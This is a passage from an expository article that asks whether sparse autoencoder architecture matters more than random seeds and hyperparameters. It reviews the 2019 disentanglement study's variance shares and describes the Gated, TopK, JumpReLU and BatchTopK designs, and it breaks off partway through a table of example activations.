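# Does the choice of sparse autoencoder architecture matter more than seeds and hyperparameters?

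## The question and the parts of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. To find out what the larger network represents, researchers try to interpret these directions as properties of the text, such as its language or subject. SAEs come in several designs, or architectures, and much of the research on them consists of proposing a new one and showing that it does better than the last.

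A researcher may report that architecture A beats architecture B, or that a language model contains some feature F because one unit of a trained SAE responds to F. In both cases the result comes from a particular SAE, trained from one random starting point and at one level of sparsity, and the reader needs to know whether a different starting point or level would have changed it. There is precedent for this concern in research on disentangled representations, where each unit of a network should track one factor of variation in the data. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) concluded that random seeds and tuning matter more than the choice of training objective.

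Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, describes progress on SAE architectures as a series of small comparisons, with later work building on whichever variant won. If a variant won because of a lucky seed, the mistake can spread to that later work. On claims about features, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that steering a model or removing knowledge from it through an SAE feature presupposes that the feature is stable, and that researchers must label features afresh after every training run if the runs disagree. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, quantify this stability as the probability that a similar feature reappears in an independently trained SAE.

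### Why researchers decompose activations

A single neuron in a network often responds to several unrelated concepts, and such a neuron is called polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make it hard to interpret a network neuron by neuron, which would be the simplest method. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers at first hoped this method would work.

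The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Activation vectors in GPT-2 Small, a language model common in SAE experiments, have 768 dimensions, so at most 768 feature directions can be mutually perpendicular. If the model represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and a reading along one direction also picks up part of every overlapping feature present on the same input. This interference does limited harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then seldom occur together. Shi and colleagues give an extreme case in which two features share a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a nonlinear decoder recovers both almost perfectly, while every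 linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. They add that polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, when feature directions are perpendicular but do not line up with the neurons.

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model. Researchers have to estimate the feature directions from the model's activations, and an SAE is one way to do this.

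### Encoder, decoder and loss

The basic design uses a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For an activation vector $x$, the encoder computes $m$ numbers and the decoder turns them back into an estimate of $x$:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

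Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the bias vectors $b$ so as to lower, over many millions of activations, the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

The squared term measures the reconstruction error. The other term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the hidden units' activations multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ makes the activations sparser but the reconstruction worse.

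Each of the $m$ hidden units is a latent. Latent $i$ has an encoder direction, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ used to compute its activation $f_i(x)$, and a decoder direction $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ that the activation scales. The reconstruction is $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$, where most terms in the sum are zero. The set of decoder directions is the dictionary, and $m$ is the width of the SAE. A latent is distinct from a feature, which is the property or direction in the language model that the latent is meant to capture but may capture badly.

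A latent is active on an input when $f_i(x) > 0$. L0 is the average number of latents active per input, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. The loss penalises the L1 sum instead of L0 because L0 is a count, so its gradient is zero wherever it is defined. The standard recipe also fixes every decoder direction $d_i$ at length one. Without that constraint, halving $f_i(x)$ and doubling $d_i$ would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

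### What a seed fixes and what researchers tune

A training seed is the number that starts the random number generator for a training run. It always determines the initial weights, and in some studies it determines other things too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the initial weights and showed every SAE the same data in the same order. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), the seed also selects the data samples. An evaluation seed determines the sampling inside a benchmark and leaves the SAE unchanged.

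Using the same seed can also make SAEs agree, and this agreement can be mistaken for a discovery. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection, was initialised with the same seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the matches other researchers had found between SAEs on neighbouring layers depend on this shared seed.

Hyperparameters are the settings a researcher chooses before training. For SAEs the main ones are sparsity, width, learning rate and the number of training tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). For *SAEBench*, a widely used suite of eight measures, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs at widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, aiming at six L0 values from 20 to 640. They trained every SAE with a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ and a budget of 500 million tokens. Fixing these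 settings makes the architectures easier to compare, but it could understate the performance of an architecture that would do better at a different learning rate.

Changing only the width of an SAE changes which latents it learns. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two latents. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-latent solution because it is sparser, even though it has no latent for "blue".

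Sparsity is hard to hold constant across SAEs. Some architectures let the researcher set the number of active latents (L0) directly, but with an L1 penalty the researcher sets the penalty's weight, $\lambda$, and measures L0 afterwards. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ReLU SAEs with 16,000 latents on Google's Gemma-2-2B language model. After 500 million tokens, L0 was about 1,290 with $\lambda$ at 0.012 and 914 with $\lambda$ at 0.015. L0 also varied with the amount of training. With $\lambda$ at 0.012, it was about 1,400 after 5 million tokens. Two SAEs with the same penalty can therefore differ in sparsity, and a comparison between them partly measures that difference.

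"Architecture" covers several parts of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), so the claim that architecture matters could mean that any one of them matters. Karvonen and colleagues sort the newer designs by what each alters. Gated SAEs change the structure of the network; TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU change the rule that decides which latents are active; Matryoshka changes the loss. In practice, these changes often occur together. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest activations, so it doesn't need the L1 penalty, and it usually gains an extra loss term that revives latents that have stopped firing. The Matryoshka SAEs in SAEBench use the BatchTopK activation rule, so comparing them with a BatchTopK SAE tests the Matryoshka loss more or less by itself, while comparing them with a basic ReLU SAE tests the loss and the activation rule at once.

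### Which features a run learns, and what score it gets

A change of seed or architecture can affect both which features an SAE learns and how well it scores. These need separate measurements because SAEs that learn different features can score alike. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly, by keeping a latent for each, but would explain nothing about the model.

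Ghosh and colleagues show that real SAEs can reconstruct activations well even when few of their latents match those of a reference SAE. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on small samples of Gemma-2-2B activations and used an SAE trained on 500 million tokens as the reference. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2.2% of latents had a close counterpart in it. At 50 million tokens, 28.9% did.

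To say whether two SAEs have learned the same features, a researcher compares directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones. The difficulty is that latents have no natural order. Anyone can shuffle the latents of an SAE, moving the encoder rows and decoder columns together, and the shuffled SAE computes exactly the same function. Latent 5 in one run therefore has no reason to correspond to latent 5 in another. (Ghosh and colleagues list three matched pairs of latents from a separate ReLU comparison, and in two of them the index is identical in both SAEs. That would be a remarkable coincidence with independent initial weights, so the runs in that comparison probably shared a seed.)

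Suppose that two SAEs have three latents each, with these cosine similarities between their decoder directions:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| $a_2$ | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| $a_3$ | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

Comparing latents by index, $a_1$ with $b_1$ and so on, gives an average of 0.10, which makes the SAEs look unrelated. Pairing each latent with its nearest neighbour gives 0.72, but uses $b_3$ twice and leaves out $b_1$. One-to-one matching gives each latent a single partner and chooses the pairing with the highest total. Here it matches $a_1$ with $b_3$, $a_2$ with $b_1$ and $a_3$ with $b_2$, for an average of 0.70. Three latents allow only six pairings, few enough to check by hand. For thousands of latents, researchers use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best pairing without trying them all.

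Song and colleagues call this average the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). For dictionaries $A$ and $B$, with $n$ the width of the smaller one and $M$ ranging over all one-to-one pairings of size $n$,

$$\mathrm{MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{M} \sum_{(i,j)\in M} \frac{|\langle a_i, b_j\rangle|}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_j\|}$$

The same formula works when $B$ is a set of known true features, as in experiments on synthetic data.

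An MCC of 0.70 could come from latents that all match moderately well, or from a mixture of latents that match almost exactly and latents that match poorly. Paulo and Belrose found a mixture, with similarities clustering around a high value and a low one, so they count shared latents instead of averaging similarities. They match latents once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and call a latent shared if both matchings give it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. In the example, two of the three latents would pass by decoder direction alone, but only one would count as shared if the encoder similarity of $a_2$ and $b_1$ were 0.62.

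The threshold is a convention and can differ between models. Leask and colleagues, who compare SAEs of different widths by nearest neighbour, set it at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope after exploratory analysis. A percentage of shared latents therefore means little without its matching rule and threshold. An unmatched latent can still be meaningful, because the other run may have missed it. Paulo and Belrose found that many unmatched latents are quite interpretable.

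### Dividing the spread of scores

For scores, the question is how much of the spread across many trained SAEs comes from the architecture, how much from the hyperparameters and how much from the seed. The scores below are invented.

| Architecture | Sparsity setting | One seed | Another seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | low L0 | 74 | 70 | 72 |
| A | high L0 | 78 | 82 | 80 |
| B | low L0 | 74 | 78 | 76 |
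| B | high L0 | 86 | 82 | 84 |

The eight scores have a mean of 78 and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 24. Architecture A averages 76 and B averages 80. If every SAE scored its architecture's average, the variance would be 4, so architecture accounts for 4/24, or 17%, of the variance. If every SAE scored the mean of its row, the variance would be 20, so architecture and sparsity together account for 20/24, or 83%. The seed accounts for the remaining 17%. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a later version of the disentanglement study, calculates its shares the same way but uses a regression instead of hand arithmetic.

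B is better than A by four points at both sparsity settings. A researcher who ran each once at high L0 could still see both score 82 and report a tie. One who compared A at high L0 with B at low L0 would probably conclude that A is better.

Chanin also scores each SAE at several snapshots during training, so he splits the variance a little differently. He takes the variance of the variants' means, the average variance among seeds of the same variant, and the average variance among snapshots of the same run, and divides each by the sum of all three. A small share for the variants can arise by chance, because the means of a few noisy runs will differ anyway. When Chanin simulated pure noise for a design with four variants, three seeds and nine snapshots, the variants' share exceeded 5% in about a fifth of the trials and 10% in about one in fifty.

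A variance share also depends on which SAEs are compared. If we drop the low-L0 rows from the invented table, the architecture share rises from 17% to 50%, although B still leads by four points. If we then replace B with a poor design that scores 58 and 62, the share rises to 96%. We therefore can't say whether architecture matters more than seeds and tuning without specifying the architectures and the range of settings. For example, sparsity will account for more of the variance when L0 ranges from 20 to 640 than when it ranges from 50 to 100, provided that the measure responds to sparsity at all.

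Chanin tested how closely benchmark measures agree when ranking SAEs, using two panels of four. One panel was deliberately varied, with two architectures at two sparsity levels, and agreement was moderate, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. The other had four variants of a single architecture, Matryoshka, that differed in one setting, and the correlation was 0.08. He had the resources to repeat seeds only for the Matryoshka panel, so his variance shares compare a hyperparameter with the seed and don't cover architecture.

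## The 2019 disentanglement study

By 2018 several groups had proposed training objectives for learning disentangled representations, each meant to improve on earlier ones. Francesco Locatello and six colleagues at ETH Zurich, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and Google retrained six of these methods under identical conditions to see how much the objective mattered. Their paper, *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, first appeared in 2018 and was published at a machine learning conference in 2019.

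### Six objectives under one protocol

The images in the study vary in a few known factors, such as an object's shape, size and position. The aim was to learn a representation in which each factor has its own dimension, using only unlabeled images.

Most methods for this build on the variational autoencoder (VAE). Like an SAE, a VAE has an encoder and a decoder, but it compresses its input instead of expanding it. Here, an image of 64 × 64 pixels becomes ten numbers. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each of the ten dimensions, and the decoder reconstructs the image from a random sample of that distribution. Training maximises

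$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $x$ is the image and $z$ the representation. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution $q$ departs from a fixed prior $p$, in which the dimensions are independent. With $\beta = 1$ this is the plain VAE. Each of the six objectives modifies or adds to the second term, and each has one main number, the regularisation strength, that the team varied.

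| Objective | What it does | Strengths tried |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | multiplies the second term by β | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 16 |
| AnnealedVAE | holds the second term near a target that rises during training | 5, 10, 25, 50, 75, 100 (final target) |
| FactorVAE | penalises dependence between dimensions, using a second network to estimate it | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 100 |
| β-TCVAE | penalises the same dependence, using random samples to estimate it | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
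| DIP-VAE-I | penalises correlation between the encoder's means | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 |
| DIP-VAE-II | penalises correlation between the sampled values | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 |

The team trained all six objectives at all six strengths with 50 seeds on seven data sets, for a total of 12,600 models. Training them all would take a single graphics processor about two and a half years. Every model used the same convolutional network, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and number of training steps. Four of the data sets are versions of dSprites, a collection of simple white shapes: the original, one with random colours, one with a noisy background and one with patches of Munch's *The Scream* behind the shapes. The other three are Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D.

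Each model was scored on six metrics, all of which use the true factors. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores test whether a simple classifier can tell from the representation which factor was held fixed across a batch of images. (FactorVAE is also the name of an objective.) The Mutual Information Gap (MIG) and the SAP score measure the gap in informativeness between the two dimensions most informative about each factor. DCI Disentanglement and Modularity measure whether each dimension responds to only one factor.

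### Objective, strength and seed

For each data set and metric, Locatello's team used a regression to predict a model's score from its objective alone. This explained 37% of the variance on average. The combination of objective and strength, which gives 36 categories, explained 59%, so strength added 22 percentage points. The team attributed the remaining 41% to the seed.

The seed's share is a remainder, so it also includes any noise from the scoring, which uses random samples of images. That noise appears to be small. *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition* (2021) trained models with eight seeds each and found that scores varied much less between evaluations of one model than between seeds. Chance also can't account for much of the 59%. Each data set has 1,800 models, and sorting that many random scores into 36 categories would explain only about 2% of their variance.

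The paper concludes that "random seeds and hyperparameters seem to matter more than the model choice". Together, seeds and hyperparameters do account for more of the variance than the objective (63% against 37%), but this compares two sources of variance with one. Taken alone, strength accounts for less than the objective (22%), and the seed for only slightly more (41%). The same figures would equally support the claim that objectives and hyperparameters matter more than seeds, by 59% to 41%.

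The averages also hide large differences between data sets. The appendix lists the variance explained for every metric on every data set, and averaging over the six metrics gives these shares (some rows add up to 101 because of rounding):

| Data set | Objective | Strength | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Scream-dSprites | 63% | 14% | 24% |
| dSprites | 34% | 26% | 41% |
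| Color-dSprites | 33% | 31% | 36% |
| Cars3D | 25% | 16% | 60% |
| Shapes3D | 20% | 36% | 44% |
| Noisy-dSprites | 19% | 13% | 68% |

On SmallNORB and Scream-dSprites, the objective matters more than regularization strength and seed combined, which is the opposite of the paper's conclusion. On the other five data sets, it matters less than the seed alone. The results also depend on the metric: averaged over the data sets, the seed accounts for 27% of the variance in DCI Disentanglement and 51% in SAP. The objective's smallest and largest shares of the variance are both in the BetaVAE score, at 1% on Cars3D and 89% on Scream-dSprites.

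Part of that 89% may be due to AnnealedVAE, which the team mentions performs poorly on Scream-dSprites. One weak method would inflate the objective's share, as the poor design did in the invented table.

A high share for the objective also doesn't show which objective to use. The regressions treat each data set separately, so the objective can explain a lot of variance on two data sets even if different objectives win on them. No objective was consistently best across data sets and metrics. On Cars3D, a lucky run at a poor strength often beat an unlucky run at a good one.

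### How the fixed settings shape the shares

The team chose six strengths per objective in advance, based partly on the ranges in earlier papers, and spread them widely enough to include useful values for different data sets. They didn't add more after seeing the results because that would have biased the comparison. They acknowledge that some objectives might have done better with other values.

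The 22% of the variance explained by strength depends on these ranges. For β-VAE, the strengths run from 1 (a plain VAE, with no extra pressure to disentangle) to 16. If the team had tried only strengths near the best one for each data set, strength would probably have explained less of the variance, and the objective and seed would have explained more.

"Hyperparameters" in the paper's conclusion also means only this one number per objective. The team never varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of dimensions or the network. Varying these would have added variance from tuning, quite possibly enough to exceed the variance from the objective. Fixing them may also have hurt some methods. The batch size was always 64, while the original experiments used 2,048 for β-TCVAE and 400 for DIP-VAE. However, the team cites evidence that β-TCVAE does about as well with small batches.

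Most of the objectives made the sampled dimensions less correlated, as their designers intended. But researchers normally use the encoder's means as the representation, and with β-VAE and β-TCVAE the means became more correlated as regularisation increased. An objective can therefore improve the quantity it penalises without improving the representation people use.

### Choosing a good run without labels

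With this much variation between runs, a practitioner needs a way to pick a good one. The team tested whether a choice made on one data set or metric carries over to another. They drew a seed, a metric and a data set at random and picked the setting with the highest score. They then compared that setting, under a new seed, with a randomly chosen model, and repeated this 10,000 times. The chosen setting did at least as well as the random model in these percentages of trials:

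| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different metric | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Chance would give 50%. Tuning clearly helps someone who has labels for the data set and knows which metric matters, but it helps very little when the data set and metric both change. Even the 80.7% shows only that good settings can be found, since a run with a new seed may still turn out badly.

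Without labels, researchers can instead select runs by quantities available during training, such as reconstruction error or the second term of the VAE loss. The team compared several of these quantities with the disentanglement metrics and found some correlations but no consistent pattern. Researchers still select runs this way. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) trained each model with ten seeds and reported the seed with the lowest reconstruction error for each family of models. The paper lists this selection method as a limitation.

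The paper's first theorem shows that no unsupervised method can disentangle arbitrary data. Suppose the data depend on two independent factors, both with a standard normal distribution. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new variables that each mix both factors but have the same joint distribution as the original pair. The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent continuous factors $z$, for which there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$ while every component of $f(z)$ depends on every factor. The proof converts each factor to a normal variable, multiplies the resulting vector by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries, and converts back. A generator could produce the same images from $z$ or from $f(z)$, so it is impossible to tell from the images which is the true set of factors, and a representation that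 disentangles one must entangle the other. A method may still succeed on particular data if its built-in preferences, or inductive biases, happen to suit them.

### The 2020 extension

The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, added a seventh metric, the Interventional Robustness Score (IRS), and a data set of photographs of a robot arm. This brought the total to over 14,000 models. The results of the selection test were almost the same, at 81.9% when the metric and data set stayed the same and 52.7% when both changed.

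The text repeats the figures of 37% and 59%, but the values in the new appendix table average 43% for the objective and 64% for objective and strength together. That leaves 36% for the seed, so on these numbers the objective matters more than the seed. Most of the change comes from IRS, where the objective explains about 70% of the variance. Without IRS, the averages are 38% and 60%, which leaves 40% for the seed, so whether the objective or the seed matters more depends on including that one metric. The paper reports that DIP-VAE-I consistently gets a lower IRS but scores much like the other methods on everything else.

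The extension also shows that two metrics can rank the same models in opposite orders. Two models trained on Shapes3D looked about equally disentangled to the researchers. The first scored higher on MIG (0.66 against 0.33), but the second scored higher on DCI Disentanglement (0.94 against 0.77). One reason is that MIG penalises a factor spread over several dimensions, whereas DCI Disentanglement penalises a dimension that responds to several factors.

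*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) concludes that it is unclear which method practitioners should use, and that good hyperparameters and good runs seem to matter more than the choice of method. It also warns that the results are easy to misread if you look at only some of the data sets, and the table of shares above supports this.

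### Challenges and later evidence

*Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) poses the most direct challenge, on selecting models without labels. It proposes Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), which scores a model by how well it agrees with other models that have the same settings but different seeds. For each pair of models, UDR measures how strongly every dimension of one relates to every dimension of the other, ignoring order and sign. The pair scores highly if each informative dimension has a single clear counterpart. A model's score is the median over its pairs.

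UDR assumes that disentangled models resemble one another while entangled ones differ. Some theory supports this for VAEs. Training pushes the decoder to separate factors by how much they affect the image, so successful runs should arrive at the same solution. Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models and found that it performed about as well as metrics that use labels. This weakens the claim that good runs can't be identified without labels, at least for VAEs, but doesn't change the variance shares. UDR also requires training several models per setting. *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) gives the usual number as 5 to 50.

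Duan and colleagues also objected to the metrics. A model may reasonably represent colour as hue and saturation or as red, green and blue. If a metric's labels use one of these systems, a run that learned the other will get a lower score. Some of the 41% may therefore reflect seeds that learned different but equally good features. The 2019 analysis can't separate these seeds from ones that learned worse features, because it compares only the runs' scores and not their representations.

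A small number of labels also solves much of the selection problem. In his doctoral thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, Locatello (2021) reports that labels for 0.01% to 0.5% of a data set were enough to train and identify disentangled models on the seven data sets he considered.

Later experiments support the finding that seeds matter, but how much depends on the method. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) found that DCI scores for β-VAE on dSprites ranged from 0.157 to 0.471 when only the seed changed. Scores for three other methods, including FactorVAE, varied little. Pooling the seed share across methods hides these differences, and average scores don't show the advantage of a more stable method. *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021) summarises the original result by calling seeds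 and hyperparameters "at least comparable" to model choice in importance. This is more cautious than the original paper's wording and fits the 37%, 22% and 41% figures better.

The result may not extend beyond closely related methods, because all six objectives are VAEs with a modified loss. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) compared a wider range over repeated seeds, including methods that don't use VAEs. On the robot-arm data set, the FactorVAE score averaged 0.152 for FactorVAE and 0.179 for β-TCVAE, but 0.617 for DisDiff-VQ, which is based on diffusion models, and 0.708 for the paper's own method. The standard deviations were between 0.017 and 0.070, so the gap between the two VAEs and the newer methods is far larger than the variation between seeds. On Cars3D, however, the two VAEs scored 0.906 and 0.855 and the paper's own method 0.877, with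 standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.09. The paper was promoting one of the methods and didn't measure how much each factor contributed to the variance, so it doesn't overturn the 2019 analysis. But it suggests that the 37% share found for six variants of one design is weak evidence about the effect of larger design changes.

Later theoretical papers get around the theorem by adding assumptions or weakening the goal. *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (2023) proves that an unsupervised method can recover a coarse, quantised version of each factor. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) claims to challenge the impossibility result directly, but its proof assumes that different factors affect the data in perpendicular directions, which is the kind of inductive bias the theorem requires. *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (2022) gives a counterexample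 to an earlier claim that factors could be recovered without supervision.

### What an SAE study would need

To copy this design, researchers would train several SAE architectures at several sparsity levels, with many seeds for each combination, and fix the grid in advance. They would use several language models or layers in place of the seven data sets. Sparsity is easier to compare across SAEs than regularization strength is across VAEs, because L0 means the same thing for every SAE, while a strength of 10 means different things for FactorVAE and DIP-VAE. The 2019 study could therefore only measure the effect of strength within each objective. An SAE study that matched L0 across architectures could separate the effect of sparsity from that of architecture and check whether the best architecture changes with sparsity.

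The main obstacle to repeating the study with SAEs is the number of seeds. Training six architectures at six sparsity levels with 50 seeds each would take 1,800 SAEs for one layer of one language model, whereas the SAEBench suite contains a little over 200 in total. Five seeds would reduce this to 180, but the shares of variance explained would then need correcting for chance. With 36 combinations and 180 SAEs, architecture and sparsity would together appear to explain about 20% of the variance even if the scores were pure noise. The nearest existing equivalent, Chanin's 2026 audit of SAEBench, repeats seeds for only one architecture.

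The study's metrics and theorem are harder to apply to SAEs. All six metrics depend on knowing the true factors, which nobody knows for a language model, so SAE researchers must use indirect measures or test on synthetic data. The theorem doesn't carry over directly because it concerns arbitrary nonlinear generators, and an SAE's decoder is linear. Independent signals that have been mixed linearly can be recovered under certain conditions, as the study notes, although superposition makes this harder.

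An SAE study would also have to compare the learned features directly. It could reuse the runs from the variance analysis, since each pair of seeds at the same setting gives one comparison of dictionaries. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) did this on a small scale, using five seeds (ten pairs) to choose a learning rate and sparsity level by UDR. Settings with higher UDR typically also had higher MCC.

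## Six designs and the comparisons that introduced them

The five newer designs each modify the L1-penalized ReLU SAE to fix a particular fault. The L1 penalty makes activations too small, which Gated and JumpReLU SAEs are designed to correct. It also gives no direct control over L0, so TopK makes L0 a hyperparameter. TopK uses the same number of latents on every input, and BatchTopK removes this restriction by letting the number vary. Matryoshka SAEs are meant to reduce feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent activates instead.

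### Shrinkage and the Gated SAE

Suppose an SAE has one latent, whose decoder direction matches the input exactly, so an activation of $f = 1$ would reconstruct the input perfectly. Training with an L1 penalty minimises $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the activation is only 0.5. This makes the reconstruction less accurate without making the SAE any sparser, since one latent is active either way. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to illustrate the problem, which researchers call shrinkage. The paper argues that a ReLU encoder both detects which latents are active and estimates how strongly, and that only the detection needs a penalty.

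A Gated SAE therefore separates the two jobs:

$$\pi_{\text{gate}}(x) = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}}$$

$$f(x) = \mathbb{1}[\pi_{\text{gate}}(x) > 0] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

The first factor is 1 for latents that the gate switches on and 0 for the rest, and the second gives the magnitudes of the active latents. Each row of $W_{\text{mag}}$ is the matching row of $W_{\text{gate}}$ multiplied by a learned positive number $e^{r_i}$. With this weight tying, a Gated SAE has two more parameters per latent than a ReLU SAE.

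The gate is a step function, so no gradient passes through it. The loss trains it indirectly:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate}}(x))\|_1 + \|x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate}}(x)))\|_2^2$$

The L1 penalty now applies to the gate's values before the step, not to the magnitudes. The last term trains the gate to switch on useful latents by reconstructing the input from the gate's values. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder because those values still shrink and would otherwise distort the dictionary. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues unfroze the copy, performance fell. The researcher still tunes $\lambda$ but no new coefficient, and running the decoder twice raises the compute for each training step by 50%.

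### TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) introduced the TopK SAE for language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. The rule applies to the pre-activations, which are the encoder's outputs before any are set to zero:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}(x)$$

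L0 is then $k$, and the penalty that caused the shrinkage is gone. The auxiliary term is meant to revive dead latents, which otherwise receive no gradient, by training those with the largest pre-activations to reconstruct the error $x - \hat{x}$. TopK replaces $\lambda$ with $k$ but adds three hyperparameters: the number of dead latents to use (typically 512), the weight $\alpha$ (typically 1/32) and the number of tokens without an activation after which a latent counts as dead (typically 10 million). Gao and colleagues found that training wasn't very sensitive to the first two.

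The JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. A pre-activation above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything below it becomes zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained such SAEs by penalising the number of active latents directly:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

For almost any single input, a tiny change in a threshold changes nothing, so the gradient of this loss with respect to the threshold is zero. The average loss over all inputs does change smoothly, because a higher threshold silences a few more activations. Its derivative is

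$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \;\big|\; \pi_i(x) = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

where $\pi_i(x)$ is the pre-activation and $p_i$ its probability density. The expectation measures how much reconstruction suffers when activations right at the threshold disappear, and $\lambda$ is the penalty saved. Training raises the threshold when the saving is larger and lowers it when the damage is larger.

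Few pre-activations fall exactly on the threshold, so the training procedure estimates the derivative from those inside a small window around it. The window's width and the initial threshold are new hyperparameters, and *Jumping Ahead* sets both to 0.001. A narrow window makes the estimate noisy, while a wide one biases it. Researchers must still tune $\lambda$ to reach a desired L0, unless they use the paper's alternative penalty, $\lambda\,(\|f(x)\|_0/L_0^{\text{target}} - 1)^2$, which is smallest when L0 equals the chosen target.

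TopK uses $k$ latents on every input, including inputs that carry little information. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ inputs, so the average per input is still $k$ but the number can vary between inputs. One of the paper's trained SAEs activated a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. The loss is the same as for TopK, including the auxiliary term and its hyperparameters.

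Under this rule, the latents active on one input depend on the other inputs in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the rule after training with one fixed threshold for all latents. The threshold is the smallest activation kept in each batch, averaged over several batches.

### Two inputs under each rule

Take an SAE with four latents and two inputs. On input A the pre-activations are 3.0, 1.2, 1.0 and −0.5, and on input B they are 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.2. The rules turn them into these activations:

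| Rule | Input A | Input B | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0, 1.2, 1.0, 0 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0 | 3 and 3 |
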